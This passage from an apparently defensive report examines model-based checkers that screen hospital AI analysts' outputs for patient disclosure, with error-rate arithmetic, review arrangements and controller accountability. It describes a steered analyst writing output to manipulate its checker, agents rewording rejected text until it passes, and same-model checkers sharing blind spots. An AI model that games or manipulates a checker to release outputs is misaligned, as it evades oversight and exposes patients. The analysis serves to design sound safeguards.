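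But a model often lacks the local facts needed to decide whether an output is safe. Its judgement can also be poor. The marking model in the Singaporean and Korean tests sometimes misjudged safety, and the auditing model in the Cliopatra experiment flagged none of the leaks. A steered analyst could also write its output to manipulate the checker, since the checker has to read it.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a disclosive output will get through. Suppose a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each version of a disclosive paragraph, independently of its other decisions. An agent that submits 20 reworded versions then has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). An agent may do this without intending harm, because rewriting a rejected text until it passes is an ordinary way to finish a task. The hospital should therefore limit resubmissions and have a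 person review outputs that are repeatedly refused.

A checker that is the same model as the analyst may also miss the same details. Suppose the model recognises 90 out of 100 identifying details. As the analyst, it removes those 90 before submitting its report. It did not recognise the other ten, so as the checker it will probably pass most of them. A test on randomly chosen details would show that the checker catches 90%, but it would catch very few of the details that actually reach it. Giving the checker different instructions might help it notice some of the details it would otherwise miss.

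A model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. The hospital would gain more from a checker that works differently or uses different information, such as a program that counts patients, a register of earlier releases or a person who knows the town. A language model is useful as an extra reader that can stop an output, but it should not be able to approve one that another check has refused.

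### How many disclosures get through?

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when disclosures are rare. Suppose AI analysts submit 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are disclosive, and the screen catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 95 + 495 = 590 flags, of which 95, about one in six, are correct. It passes the remaining 9,410 outputs, including five disclosive ones.

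The table compares ways of using this screen. It assumes that a person catches 90% of the disclosive outputs they read (a figure invented for the example), and that people's mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the screen's.

| Arrangement | Readings by people | Disclosures released |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything flagged and release the rest | 0 | 5 |
| One person reads the flagged outputs | 590 | 14.5 |
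| One person reads the flagged outputs and a random tenth of the rest | 1,531 | 14 |
| No screen, one person reads a random tenth | 1,000 | 91 |
| No screen, one person reads everything | 10,000 | 10 |
| One person reads everything, a second reads the flagged outputs | 10,590 | 1.5 |
| No screen, two people read everything | About 20,000 | 1 |

Refusing every flagged output releases fewer disclosures than having a person review the flagged outputs, because the person wrongly clears some of the 95 real disclosures. But refusing them all also blocks 495 harmless results, which researchers would not tolerate for long. In practice the person might do worse than 90%, since someone who sees five false alarms for every real disclosure may start to approve flagged outputs by habit.

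Sampling hardly reduces the number of disclosures. It is mainly useful for measuring how well the screen works, but a 10% sample is small even for that. It has only a 41% chance of including any of the five missed disclosures. Even if a perfect reader found none in the sample, the hospital could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the screen had missed 28 disclosures.

The screen is best used to decide which outputs need a second checker. This requires about half as much reading as the current British practice of having two people check everything, and releases almost as few disclosures. However, the advantage depends on the assumption that people's mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. If people also overlook the five outputs that the screen missed, the arrangement releases about six disclosures instead of 1.5.

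These figures exclude outputs that disclose something only in combination. They also grow with the number of outputs, so if agents submit ten times as many, the same screen used alone releases 50 disclosures. An error rate that was tolerable for human researchers may be too high for AI analysts, unless the hospital limits how much they submit.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Under European law, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, called the controller, is accountable for it. If the hospital releases a table as anonymous and someone can identify a patient from it, the hospital can't blame its agent. A company that runs the model on the hospital's instructions has its own duties, but the hospital remains accountable for the release. The ICO requires organisations to document and justify a conclusion that data are anonymous, and the fact that a table passed the screen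 would be a weak justification unless the screen's error rate had been measured.

If an incident makes people identifiable in data that the hospital thought anonymous, the EDPB expects the hospital to work out whether it has to notify the regulator and the people affected. The duty to notify may become lighter. According to Lewis Silkin, the governments of EU countries agreed in October 2026 on a proposal under which organisations would report a breach only if it was likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours to do so.

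Whoever in the hospital chooses the screening arrangement should be responsible for its errors. Green and colleagues assign decisions about the process and the acceptable risk to the data service, and say that it should support its checkers' judgements. If a checker misses a disclosure among 590 flagged outputs, the hospital could have predicted that error. If the hospital releases the other 9,410 outputs unread, it will also release the five disclosures among them, so a named senior person should accept that risk before any outputs are released.
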